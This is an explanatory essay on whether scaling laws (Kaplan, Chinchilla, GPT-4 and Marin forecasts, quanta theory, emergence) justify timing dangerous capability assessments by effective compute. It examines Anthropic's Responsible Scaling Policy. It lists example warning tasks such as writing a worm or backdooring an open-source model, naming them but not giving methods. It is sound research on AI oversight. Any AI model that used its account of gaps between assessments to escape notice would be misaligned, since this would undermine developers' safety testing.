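# Do scaling laws justify scheduling dangerous capability assessments by compute?

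## Why schedule dangerous capability assessments by compute?

Developers build large language models in two stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. During post-training, engineers use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions. Pretraining has historically consumed most of the computation. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2024, Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of training, put its share at perhaps 99% in many cases.

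Researchers count that computation in floating-point operations (FLOP) and call the total the model's training compute. They measure how well pretraining has gone by the pretraining loss, the model's average error on text it did not see in training. The error at each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39.

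Loss falls in a regular way as training compute grows, and researchers describe this pattern with fitted formulas called scaling laws. Joseph recalled that the pattern gave the people who trained GPT-3 at OpenAI, many of whom later moved to Anthropic, the confidence to pay for a run that was expensive for its time, because they could estimate from small models how good a large one would be.

Some developers have since used the same regularity to decide when to test a model for danger. A dangerous capability assessment is a round of tests for abilities that could help cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. Joseph said that Anthropic tested Claude 3 with multiple-choice biology questions and with trials in which people attempted relevant tasks using either Claude or only a search engine. Such tests are slow, and models keep changing during them,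 so a developer has to decide how much change to allow between rounds.

### The protocol of 2023

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published in September 2023 when the evaluation group was called ARC Evals, sets out the general scheme. A developer states in advance which capabilities its current protections can handle, tests for early signs of capabilities beyond those, and stops scaling if better protections are not ready in time. METR acknowledged that the scheme depends on tests that catch early signs reliably without constant false alarms, and that nobody could promise such tests were possible.

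Anthropic (2023) put the scheme into practice with version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels used in pathogen laboratories, and placed its models of the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined catastrophes as events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

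A model needs stronger safeguards once it reaches the start of the next level, which is the threshold of concern. Testing directly for that threshold would detect a dangerous model only after it existed. Anthropic therefore built warning tests designed to trigger at a somewhat lower level of capability. Joseph called these warning points yellow lines and the thresholds red lines. The distance between them is the safety buffer, which Anthropic aimed to make sixfold in effective compute.

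For autonomy, the warning test was a set of tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. The policy's five examples included writing a simple worm that spreads to undefended machines on a test network, planting a backdoor in an open-source language model, and getting into a server through a known kind of database flaw. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and the warning triggered if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic described the 50% mark as a conservative choice meant to create the buffer. But it gave no way to show that a model passing half the tasks had a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger begins, so the sixfold figure was a design goal and no one had measured it.

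Anthropic's tests were due after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning, tools and the like. If a test triggered a warning and the next level's protections were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue. Otherwise, it would pause training and investigate. If the test turned out to have been too cautious, the company would write a new one. If the model had already passed the threshold of concern, the company would lock down access to the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and consider deleting them.

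The schedule depends on effective compute, which Anthropic defined as roughly the compute it would have taken to train a model without any improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. If a new model uses twice the FLOP of the last one tested, and better methods make each operation twice as effective, then effective compute has risen fourfold and an assessment is due.

Nobody can directly measure the value of better methods, so Anthropic proposed to track how capabilities scale, with loss on a test set as its example. This would work roughly as follows. Engineers train a series of models with the old recipe and plot loss against compute. They measure the new model's loss and use the curve to find how much compute the old recipe would need to reach it. They divide this figure by the corresponding figure for the last model tested. If the ratio is four or more, a new assessment is due.

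### Why an interval, and why four

Anthropic's case for testing at intervals was practical. Developers train models in discrete sizes, so capability increases in jumps. Testing a model partway through training takes effort, and serious tests are slow because testers probably have to fine-tune the model first to bring out its capabilities. A half-trained model may also look weaker than it is because it has not yet gone through the later stages of training. Continuous testing was therefore impractical, but any gap between tests creates a risk of overshooting. Anthropic used the interval to limit the overshoot and the buffer to absorb it.

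Anthropic's experience confirmed that the tests were burdensome. Joseph said that all of the company's planning for the Claude 3 run depended on the tests, which had to take place partway through training, and that multiple teams were working on them. In October 2024 Anthropic extended its calendar trigger from three months to six. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its changelog that the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

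A developer could also test before each release, or purely by the calendar. Testing only before release leaves a gap that mattered to Anthropic, because some of the danger comes from merely possessing a model, and a thief could steal the weights during training. Testing only by the calendar could be too slow, since a single large run can greatly advance a company's models in a few weeks. *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (Amodei, 2023) put the growth of available computation at eightfold a year. If training runs kept to that pace, compute alone would take eight months to rise fourfold, and a three-month schedule would require two tests in that time. The compute trigger is useful when one run uses far more effective compute than the last. Raw FLOP would be simpler to count than effective compute, but it would miss every gain from better methods.

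None of this explains why Anthropic chose a fourfold interval, and the company gave no reason. It noted that the buffer was larger than the interval, which let training continue while the tests ran, and that higher safety levels might warrant a test after every twofold rise. Both points would apply equally well to a threefold or fivefold interval. The choice of four looks like a compromise between the burden of testing and the size of a possible overshoot, and it does not follow from any scaling law.

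### The argument in four premises

The practical reasons explain why a developer would want an interval between assessments, but they do not show that measuring it in effective compute keeps anyone safe. Showing that requires an argument from predictability, which Anthropic's policy assumes but does not spell out. The argument can be stated as four premises.

1. Pretraining loss falls smoothly as compute grows.
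2. Loss tracks general capability, so that a model with a lower loss is also better across a broad range of downstream tasks, meaning anything people ask a model to do after pretraining.
3. Performance on hazardous tasks moves with general capability, without large jumps.
4. Gains from other sources, such as post-training, better tools or more computation at the time of use, can be counted in the same unit.

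If all four hold, a model within a small multiple of the last tested model's effective compute can be only slightly more dangerous than that model. The developer can then wait to test again until effective compute exceeds that multiple.

The claim about loss is the safest of the four, partly because if engineers infer effective compute from loss, then loss falls smoothly as effective compute rises by definition. It remains to be tested whether the old recipe's loss curve is regular enough to infer compute from loss, and whether it stays regular beyond the largest model trained so far. The case for scheduling assessments by compute therefore depends mostly on the steps from loss to danger.

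A model could improve a great deal at a dangerous subject, such as growing a pathogen, while its loss hardly changed, because loss is an average over all kinds of text and only a tiny part of that text bears on the subject. Anthropic later adopted a measure more closely tied to dangerous capabilities. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, called for a full assessment when a model was notably better on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, and defined "notably" as a fourfold or greater rise in effective compute. The company planned to track effective compute during pretraining on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science. This approach gives up some of the regularity that made loss attractive, since scores on particular tasks need not change as smoothly as an average over all text. Anthropic called the measurement an open research question and reserved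 the right to replace the metric.

Anthropic never relied on one unit to measure every gain. Its 2023 definition of effective compute did mention fine-tuning techniques, but loss on a test set cannot measure their gains, because fine-tuning aims at something other than predicting text. The three-month interval between assessments covered those gains instead. In 2025 Anthropic said explicitly that it counted post-training gains in calendar time because it had no metric for them. This assumes that techniques improve at a tolerable rate. The commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accepted a six-month interval for the time being, but argued that it would become uncomfortable once models came closer to being dangerous and progress sped up.

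### Predictable trend, unpredictable skills

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the policy at the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom on 1 November 2023, six weeks after it took effect. He told governments that the general trend of rapid improvement is predictable, but that it is very difficult to predict when an AI system will acquire a specific skill, including a dangerous one such as building biological weapons. He compared the situation to a car industry in which each new model had some chance of spontaneously gaining a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. He therefore argued for testing often, at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve, because a company could otherwise create a dangerous capability without knowing it.

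Scheduling assessments by compute seems to assume that dangerous capabilities emerge predictably, but its most prominent advocate justified it on the grounds that they don't. If these capabilities can appear without warning, it is hard to see why a fourfold increase in compute between assessments should be safe, while frequent testing seems less urgent if they can't.

The two positions are compatible because a skill can appear at an unpredictable time and still grow gradually afterwards. Let W be the effective compute at which a warning test first triggers, and T the effective compute at which the model reaches the threshold of concern. The schedule doesn't need a forecast of W, because the first assessment after a warning appears will detect it, whenever that is. It does need the ratio T/W to be reliably larger than the assessment interval, with some margin for the time that testing takes.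 This requirement limits how much can change within one interval, which is much weaker than requiring an exact forecast, and it is consistent with Amodei's remarks.

They are equally compatible with its failure. A skill that arrives all at once, like the rocket boost in his comparison, would have a T/W close to one, and neither a fourfold nor a twofold interval would catch it in time. Amodei said the general trend is predictable, but the bound concerns specific hazardous skills, which he considered unpredictable. Frequent testing makes sense under his description because it shortens the time a dangerous model goes unnoticed. Whether it also finds the danger in advance depends on how steeply hazardous abilities rise.

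Joseph named sudden capability jumps as a possible way for the system to fail, and said it would be "really scary" if only a week of training separated the yellow and red lines. He added that Anthropic had in practice set its tests far enough from the real danger to leave time to adjust, but he cited no measurement of that margin. Measuring it would be hard, because T is unknown until some model reaches the threshold.

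In October 2024, the company kept the fourfold trigger but dropped the sixfold buffer, saying that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer needed with confidence. It replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling would affect test results. The interval between assessments therefore no longer had the stated margin meant to make it safe. The decision is easy to understand administratively, since a company can measure a fourfold rise but not a sixfold distance to a model it has not built, but the predictability argument needs both the trigger and the buffer.

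### Compute triggers in late 2026

Anthropic's policy no longer uses a compute trigger to time assessments. Version 2.2 still contained one in May 2025, and a comprehensive rewrite followed in February 2026. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models' capabilities and safeguards every three to six months. It must also produce an additional analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy doesn't define "significantly" by a multiple of compute. The old unit still appears in a footnote about the pace of research, where a threefold rise in compute and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency make a ninefold "effective scaleup", which helps to define a doubling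 in the rate of AI progress.

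## How predictable is pretraining loss as compute grows?

Premise 1 depends on how regular the loss curve is, both among the models engineers have already trained and beyond the largest of them.

No model can bring the loss (formally, the cross-entropy) on real text down to zero. Many words could follow "she put the keys on the", and even perfect knowledge of English would not determine which one does. The average loss that would remain with such knowledge is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes. The rest of a model's loss is the reducible loss.

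### The formulas of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Loss followed a power law in model size, in data and in compute, as long as the other quantities were not the bottleneck:

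L = (N_c / N)^0.076

L = (D_c / D)^0.095

L = (C_c / C)^0.050

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and C is the training compute, assuming the developer splits it optimally between model size and training length. The fitted constants N_c (8.8 × 10^13 parameters), D_c (5.4 × 10^13 tokens) and C_c (about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP) set the height of each curve. They depend on how the text is tokenized and have no deeper meaning. The exponents set the steepness. The exponent for compute is 0.050, so each doubling of compute multiplies the loss by 0.966 at any model size. Kaplan and colleagues found that this pattern held over eight orders of magnitude in compute.

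These formulas have no term for irreducible loss, so their predicted loss approaches zero as compute grows without limit. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend flattening in their data but wrote that it had to flatten before the loss reached zero.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added the missing term. At DeepMind they trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted the losses with one formula, now usually called the Chinchilla scaling law:

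L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (Hoffmann et al., 2022) fits pretraining loss with the formula L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, estimated at 1.69. A/N^α is the loss from the model's limited size, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34. B/D^β is the loss from limited training data, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so total compute is C ≈ 6ND.

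The two groups disagreed about how to divide compute between model size and training data. With ten times more compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset only 1.8 times larger, while Hoffmann and colleagues would have increased both in equal proportion. To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every task. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of training steps shrinks over a run. Kaplan's group had used the same schedule length for every run, which made short runs perform worse than they could have.

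### What a fourfold rise in compute buys

The Chinchilla formula gives the share of reducible loss that a fourfold or sixfold rise in compute would remove. If a developer splits compute in the best way, N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D grows as C^(α/(α+β)), which here means C^0.45 and C^0.55. Substituting these into the formula makes the size term and the data term shrink at the same rate:

reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)) = C^(−0.154)

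Quadrupling compute multiplies the reducible loss by 4^−0.154, or 0.81, a 19% reduction. A sixfold increase reduces it by 24%. These percentages are the same at any starting point. The table below starts from Chinchilla's model size and amount of training data.

| | Chinchilla | Compute × 4 | Compute × 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss | 0.247 | 0.199 | 0.187 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.89 | 1.88 |
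| Reducible loss removed | | 19% | 24% |
| Fall in total loss | | 2.4% | 3.1% |

Small changes in loss, such as a 2.4% fall, go with large changes in ability. *GPT 4.5*, notes on a discussion of OpenAI's model of that name, quotes a speaker who described each major GPT number as a hundredfold step. By the Chinchilla exponent, a hundredfold rise in compute removes about half of the reducible loss. On a log scale, a fourfold rise is a little under a third of such a step.

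These changes in loss are so small that it is hard to infer compute from them. Near Chinchilla's scale, a 1% error in the measured loss shifts the inferred compute by a factor of about 1.7. The estimate also depends on the formula. Kaplan's compute curve treats all loss as reducible, so engineers who used it to interpret the same 2.4% fall would conclude that compute had risen only 1.6-fold and that no assessment was due. The comparison is only illustrative because the two groups used different text, but it shows how much a fourfold trigger depends on the irreducible loss, which nobody can measure directly.

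### When the curve stops applying

A scaling law describes a family of models. According to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, these models usually share an architecture and training distribution, and differ only in parameter count and training size. The runs also need to be well tuned, since a poor learning rate raises the loss at any scale.

Changing the training data changes what the loss measures. Code, for example, can be easier to predict than prose, so a model trained on more code can show a lower loss without being better at anything else. Some of the regularity remains when the data changes. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on other kinds of text and found that the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount but improved in step with the loss on the original kind. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on a web dataset and on GitHub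 code, the best split of compute between model size and data stayed close to equal. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* finds simple formulas linking the losses of models trained on different datasets, which still held at 20 times the largest compute budget used to fit them. A developer who changes the data mix can therefore use the old curve to predict the new one, but only after training some models on the new mix.

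Loss is harder to predict when training repeats data. Hoffmann and colleagues said their results applied to training runs that pass over the data at most once. For a fixed amount of data, their formula predicts a lower loss for every increase in model size, but a large network that sees a small dataset many times can memorise it and get worse at predicting new text. Chinchilla itself exceeded the one-pass limit on its Wikipedia text, which it went through 3.4 times, although Wikipedia made up only 1% of the mix.

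A better training recipe lowers the whole loss curve, sometimes by a lot. The Chinchilla formula gives a reducible loss of 0.303 for Gopher and 0.247 for Chinchilla, which is 19% lower. A small part of the drop comes from Chinchilla's slightly larger compute under the 6ND approximation, but most comes from a better split between parameters and data. That split reduced loss nearly as much as a fourfold increase in compute, which is a full assessment interval. A developer counting only FLOP would have seen almost no difference between the two models.

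Effective compute describes the shift from a better training recipe well if the new loss curve is as steep as the old one. The recipe is then equivalent to the same multiple of compute at every scale, so engineers can measure the multiple on small models and apply it to large ones. If the steepness also changes, the multiple depends on the scale, and a gain measured on small models may not carry over.

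Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the steepness stays fixed. In their account, general features of Transformers make the loss fall as the inverse of the network's width, the inverse of its depth, and the inverse cube root of training time, while the data and architectural details affect only the coefficients. If the three contributions add, as the terms of the Chinchilla formula do, then reducible loss at the best split of compute falls as C^(−1/6). A fourfold rise in compute would remove 21% of it and a sixfold rise 26%, close to the Chinchilla figures. However, this is a position paper, and it covers only current language models.

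### How firm the fitted numbers are

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found mistakes in the best-known fit, which Hoffmann and colleagues had published. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, they reconstructed data from the original plots and tried to reproduce the formula, but the published coefficients did not fit the reconstructed data. The fitting software had stopped before it found the best values, and Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the coefficients enough to bias predictions. The published confidence intervals were also implausibly narrow. Intervals that narrow would have required over 600,000 experiments, and Hoffmann and colleagues had probably run fewer than 500.

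*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check on 115 points recovered from one of the original figures. Its interval on the exponent that governs how model size should grow with compute was more than 40 times wider than the published one. It estimated the exponent at about 0.50, which supports the original advice to scale model size and data together.

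These corrections affect the predicted level of loss much more than the change over one interval. At 70 billion parameters, a rounding error of 0.005 in α changes the size term by about 13%, because the exponent acts on a very large number. When compute rises fourfold, the same error changes the share of reducible loss removed by about a tenth of a percentage point. Larger errors matter more, but even if the true compute exponent were 0.10 or 0.20 instead of 0.154, a fourfold rise would remove 13% or 24% of the reducible loss. The worked example is therefore a fair guide to the effect of one interval, but its coefficients are unreliable for forecasting a particular run.

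Forecasts far beyond the data are less reliable. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the line relating compute to the lowest achievable loss bends slightly as models grow, so fits to their smallest, middle and largest runs gave different projections. They left the bend out of their formula and had only two comparable large runs to test the formula on.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) explains how errors in small runs spread into a forecast. If the irreducible loss is known, fitting a scaling law means drawing a straight line through points on a logarithmic graph, and the forecast is a weighted sum of the plotted values. Errors at the ends of the range affect the forecast most because they tilt the line. Suppose an engineer trains five models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and forecasts a run 100 times larger than the largest of them. A 1% error in the reducible loss of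 the middle model moves the forecast by 0.2%, but the same error in the largest model moves it by 1%. The largest small run is also the most expensive, so engineers are least able to repeat it.

Researchers still disagree about which formula and fitting method to use. *Systematic Biases in IsoFLOP Parabola Fits* re-examines a popular shortcut for finding the best model size, in which researchers train models of several sizes with the same compute and fit a parabola to the losses. It warns that this shortcut can mislead when parameters and data have unequal exponents. *Skaling* (2026) compares a new formula with two established ones, fitting all three with the same procedure and testing them on the largest runs, which are excluded from the fit.

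Whether a scaling law predicts too high or too low a loss matters for safety testing. In *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026), a fitted Chinchilla formula overestimated the loss of the largest models it was extrapolated to, which had about 1.1 billion parameters. A developer that planned its tests from such a curve would end up with a better model than it expected. If it instead measured the new model's loss and used the curve to infer effective compute, it would overestimate that compute and test too early, which is the safer mistake.

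### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

The best-known public test of these methods on a large commercial model is now more than three years old. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that a run of that size was too expensive to tune by trial and error, so the company built training methods that behaved predictably from small scales to large ones. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, and without using any of its partial results, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss with this formula:

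L(C) = aC^b + c

Here c is the irreducible loss, and a and b are fitted constants, with b negative so that loss falls as compute rises. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained in the same way as GPT-4 but with about 10,000 times less compute. It measured loss on code from its own codebase, which was not in the training data. It reported that the forecast was highly accurate and showed GPT-4's loss on the fitted line.

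The GPT-4 Technical Report does not give a numerical error for its prediction, or GPT-4's compute, architecture or data. Outsiders can see that GPT-4's loss lies on the fitted line but cannot repeat the fit. The result is still impressive, because the extrapolation covered several orders of magnitude of compute, while an assessment interval covers only a factor of four. It applies only to models that share a training recipe, and OpenAI had designed this recipe to behave predictably.

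OpenAI also forecast something closer to a practical skill: performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that each require writing a Python function. A model's pass rate on a problem is the fraction of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average of −log(pass rate) over a group of problems was roughly a constant times C^−k, where k is positive, so as compute grows the average shrinks toward zero and the pass rates approach 100%. The logarithm makes this average resemble a loss, which helps explain why it followed a regular trend when ordinary task scores often do not.

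Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered forecasts of how well it would do on a set of problems, based on models with about 1,000 times less compute. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The forecast for the third easiest group, the one OpenAI displayed, was very accurate. Four of the other five forecasts were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

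The method only worked for problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once given enough attempts, because the pass rate of a model that never succeeds is too low to estimate. This seriously limits its use in dangerous capability testing, where developers most want forecasts for tasks that their current models cannot do at all. OpenAI showed that it could predict how an existing skill would improve, but this is little evidence that it could predict when a new skill would appear.

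OpenAI gave an example of a skill that it could not have predicted in this way. In the hindsight neglect task, a model reads about a bet, including the odds, the stakes and the result, and has to judge whether taking the bet was the right decision. The answer depends on the odds and stakes, but the result can mislead a model, as when someone takes a terrible bet and wins. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Accuracy fell with scale among OpenAI's earlier models, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted an even lower score for GPT-4, even though the forecast of its loss was accurate.

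OpenAI wrote that accurately predicting future capabilities was important for safety. It said it planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before large training runs began, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. That would have been stricter than its GPT-4 exercise, in which it forecast the loss after training had started and registered the coding forecasts before training ended.

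### Registered forecasts since 2023

Marin, an open project that trains language models, has since done something comparable and published more of the details. In 2026 it released Delphi, a set of models built from a single recipe at many scales. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the team registered a forecast of the largest run's final loss in advance, using 300 times less compute than the run itself. The result was within 0.2% of the forecast. Near Chinchilla's scale, an error of 0.2% in loss corresponds to about 11% in compute, which is small compared with a fourfold interval. Marin also released the models and the data behind its plots, so others can check the fit.

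The largest Delphi run used 10^23 FLOP, less than a fifth of the compute that Hoffmann and colleagues gave for Gopher, a model from 2021. Delphi is good evidence that a careful team can predict loss with a fixed recipe, but its smaller scale makes it weaker evidence about the largest commercial runs.

*Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes a run with a different architecture, a mixture-of-experts model that activates only 16 billion of its 129 billion parameters for each token. The team registered a loss of 2.252 before training, and the run reportedly achieved a lower one. For scheduling safety tests, a lower loss than forecast means that the model has more effective compute than planned, although a small miss would hardly matter within a fourfold testing interval.

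Commercial developers still plan training runs with scaling laws. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) credits a "scaling-focused framework" for its pretraining decisions. Outsiders can judge such a method's accuracy only by comparing a forecast published in advance with the result. Even an accurate loss forecast does not establish what a model will be able to do. The speaker quoted in the GPT-4.5 notes was confident that test loss could be predicted, but called the gains in intelligence that come with lower loss "intangible, amazing, mysterious".

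## How can a task score jump while the loss falls smoothly?

Premise 2 connects a falling loss to rising ability on downstream tasks. Even if this holds on average, the score on a single task can stay flat through several rounds of scaling and then jump, while the loss stays on its fitted line. Researchers have found several reasons for this, and only some of them would still allow a well-designed test to detect a dangerous skill in advance.

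### Small jumps that average into a smooth curve

Because loss is an average, it can fall smoothly even if a model learns each separate thing abruptly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory on this point. They suppose that predicting text depends on a long list of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it. Some quanta help with many tokens and others with very few, and training picks up the most useful ones first. If the k-th most useful quantum helps on a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1), a model that has learned the first n quanta has a loss of about

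L = a + c × n^−α

Here a is the loss that remains once the model has learned everything, and c is a constant. Each new quantum lowers the loss slightly, and there are so many quanta that the curve looks smooth.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on a toy problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small network receives 100 random bits and has to determine whether three bits specific to that subtask contain an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks appear in the data far more often than others. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. Because the drops came at different times, the average loss over all 500 subtasks followed a power law.

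A model can therefore learn a rare skill with no visible change in its loss. Suppose a skill matters for one token in ten million, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to zero. The average loss falls by 0.0000005. At a loss near 2, the 0.2% margin of error in Marin's Delphi forecast is 0.004, which is 8,000 times larger than that drop.

The theory also raises a concern about testing models only at every fourfold increase in compute. Michaud and colleagues assume that the number of quanta a network can learn grows in proportion to its parameters. If a developer quadruples compute and splits the increase evenly between model size and data, both double, and by the paper's formulas the new model can learn about twice as many quanta as the last one tested. Each additional quantum helps to predict fewer tokens than any the old model had, but how often a skill helps to predict ordinary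 text is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million individual tokens in Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several. Their theory can explain this if most tokens depend on several quanta. They called the assumption that everything models learn is discrete probably their riskiest, and conceded that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one training run at each size, so some of the sudden drops could be noise. A later study, *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), reports that the theory predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. A smooth loss curve is therefore compatible with abrupt learning,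 but it is still unclear how much of large models' learning is abrupt.

### Success rates multiply

A task score can also rise steeply when every underlying ability improves gradually. Suppose a task requires 20 steps and a model completes each one independently with probability p. Its chance of finishing the task is p^20. The table shows this chance for four values of p, along with the chance of finishing a five-step task. The loss per step is −ln p, as it is for a token.

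| Reliability per step | Loss per step | Success over 5 steps | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 33% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 59% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 77% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 95% | 82% |

A tester who looked only at the 20-step task would see almost no change in the score while per-step reliability climbed to 0.80. At that level, the model would have about a 75% chance of failing all of 25 attempts.

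Whether this counts as a jump depends on how much compute separates the rows. If the loss per step fell at the Chinchilla rate, by 19% for every fourfold rise in compute, one fourfold interval would raise a 20-step success rate from 1% to about 3%, or from 12% to 18%. Moving from the top row to the bottom would take more than 14 such intervals. At that pace, multiplying the success rates of the steps explains why a score can stay near zero for a long time, but the score would not rise fast enough for a model to pass both a warning test and the threshold of concern between two assessments.

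The danger is that a model's performance on the steps of a task can improve much faster than its average loss, because a rare skill barely affects that average. If the error per step halved within one interval, from 10% to 5%, the success rate on a 20-step task would triple from 12% to 36%.

The formula is approximate. A model that corrects its mistakes will do better than p^20, and the steps are not independent if an early mistake spoils later work.

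### From likelihood to a multiple-choice score

Scores on short tests can also be less regular than the loss. Multiple-choice questions, like the biology questions Anthropic gave Claude 3, require a single answer, so a correct response doesn't depend on a long chain of steps. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found where the regularity disappears by following the calculation that turns a model's output into a score.

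1. The model assigns the correct answer a log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of its probability given the question. This is the loss with its sign reversed, for one question instead of a whole body of text.
2. Taking the exponential turns the log-likelihood into a probability. At this point the answer still competes with everything else the model could have written.
3. The scoring program discards everything except the listed choices and rescales their probabilities to add up to one.
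4. The program marks the question right if the correct choice has the largest share, and wrong otherwise.

From step 3 onwards, the result depends on the wrong answers as well as the right one. For example, a small model might give the correct answer a probability of 4% and each of three wrong answers 1%. The correct answer's share of the four answers' total probability is 57%, so the program marks the question right. A larger model gives the correct answer 6%, but it gives one tempting wrong answer 7% and the other two 1% each. The correct answer's log-likelihood improves from −3.2 to −2.8, but its share falls to 40% and the larger model gets the question wrong.

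Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues looked for this effect in twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and five families of open models, including Pythia, with up to about 13 billion parameters. For each question, they computed the correlation between training compute and score across the models in a family, where 1 means that the two rise together perfectly. On ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of science questions, the log-likelihood had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. The exponential in step 2 left this proportion unchanged when they compared only the rank order of the scores, which it preserves. The proportion fell to about 40% after step 3 and fell further after step 4. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

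Much of the relationship between score and compute is therefore lost before answers are marked right or wrong, and a more gradual scoring rule cannot restore it. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the choices, did not bring the relationship back. Averaging over many questions did not fully solve the problem either, because the effects of probability moving between wrong answers do not cancel out. Each shift's effect on accuracy depends on whether either wrong answer was close to overtaking the right one.

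Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together, which might make it possible to forecast each wrong answer separately. But for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude. They measured these correlations on individual questions, in models that are small by current standards. They also cite earlier work in which combining dozens of benchmarks made trends clearer, although forecasts of such averages have errors too.

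### The dispute over emergence

The best-known examples of sudden jumps come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022). The paper defines an ability as emergent if small models lack it and large models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. Scores stay near chance over many model sizes and then rise steeply. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, until a version trained with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP did clearly better.

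Another of their examples shows how wrong an explanation for poor performance can be before a jump. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance with a single worked example in the prompt, and the researchers who trained it suggested that its architecture or training objective might be at fault. But more compute was enough for PaLM, a later Google model with the same general design, which scored above chance after training with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly eight times as much as GPT-3 used.

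Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many such jumps come from how researchers score the answers. An arithmetic answer counts as correct only if every digit is right, so accuracy is roughly the per-token success rate raised to the power of the answer's length, as in the table above. When they scored the same GPT-3 outputs by how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, the jump became a steady improvement. They also generated many more test problems, because a test with 100 problems cannot distinguish a success rate of one in a thousand from zero, and found that even the smallest models scored above chance.

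They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. More than 92% of the abilities that Wei had listed as emergent there appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice grade, which both give full credit or none. For LaMDA, a Google model family, the jumps they examined disappeared when they replaced multiple-choice grade with the Brier score. This is compatible with the later finding that the Brier score fails to restore predictability, because an average can rise without a visible jump while the scores on individual questions remain poorly correlated with compute.

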